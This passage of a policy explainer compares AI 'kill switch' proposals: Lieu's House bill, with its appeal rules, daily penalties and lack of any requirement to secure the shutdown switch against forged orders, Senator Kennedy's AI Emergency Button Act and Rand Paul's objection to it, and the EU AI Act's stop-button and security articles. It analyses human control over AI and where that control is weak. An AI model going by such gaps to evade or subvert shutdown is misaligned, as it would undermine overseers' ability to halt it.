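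The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and **the order would stay in force during the appeal**. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives no appeal to a customer whose account the company suspends under an order, even though the customer may be the person most affected.

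The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which includes refusing to obey an order. Defying an order for 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, could cost $360 million. A company earning $500 million a year would struggle to pay that, but one earning $50 billion takes in enough to cover the $20 million daily penalty in about three and a half hours.

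### A required switch with no required lock

**The bill does not require companies to secure the shutdown mechanism itself.** They would not have to verify that an order is genuine, limit who can operate the switch, or test whether an intruder could trigger it. Within 180 days, the department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI, which might cover security. A company that acted on a forged order would probably discover the fraud when it sent its confirmation to the real department, but by then its customers would have lost the service.

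Under the bill, a technical defect in the switch also doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company even if its switch failed during an emergency.

Supporters say no law now guarantees that AI companies can stop their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and expects companies with good controls to put AI into riskier jobs sooner. Zittrain feared a similar effect with weapons, since governments that trusted a kill switch might ship more of them. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, though this doesn't show that they would agree on who should use it.

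ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments need a switch too, because someone who notices a problem in another company's system might take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A channel set up in advance would save that time, but it would also give attackers a known place to send forged shutdown orders.

Businesses worry about losing services they depend on, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as a danger. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would use them,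 but its broad definition of lost control leaves the Secretary much of the decision about when a shutdown is justified.

### Leaving the switch with the company

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it, Anews reports. Officials could not order a shutdown, so the bill would give them no new power to misuse. But a company may wait too long, because it would lose money every hour its model was offline and may be slow to admit that its product is dangerous.

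On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. He warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action. Whether the requirement would cover such software depends on how the law defines an advanced model. Lieu's bill has cost and revenue thresholds that would exclude most small medical programs, though not necessarily one built on a large company's model.

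Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut for passing Kennedy's bill, although The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* describes the bill as killed. The Senate could still take it up in the ordinary way, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that there was no timetable for a vote. Lieu's measure is also still a bill, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

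### Stopping and security in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers stopping and security in neighbouring articles, which both apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, an overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The overseer usually works for the organisation using the system, so stopping it at one employer need not affect any other.

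Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article doesn't mention the stop button, but an outsider who pressed it would be changing how the system performs, so a maker would probably have to protect the button to comply. Together, the two articles come closer than Lieu's bill to requiring a stop button that authorised people can use but attackers can't.

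Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't settle how a system can resist attackers and still let its overseer stop it. A maker could satisfy Article 15 with a login so strict that the overseer can't stop the system in time, but would then struggle to satisfy Article 14. The articles also don't give a government the power to switch off a general-purpose service like Fable 5. Both articles are already law, but the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.
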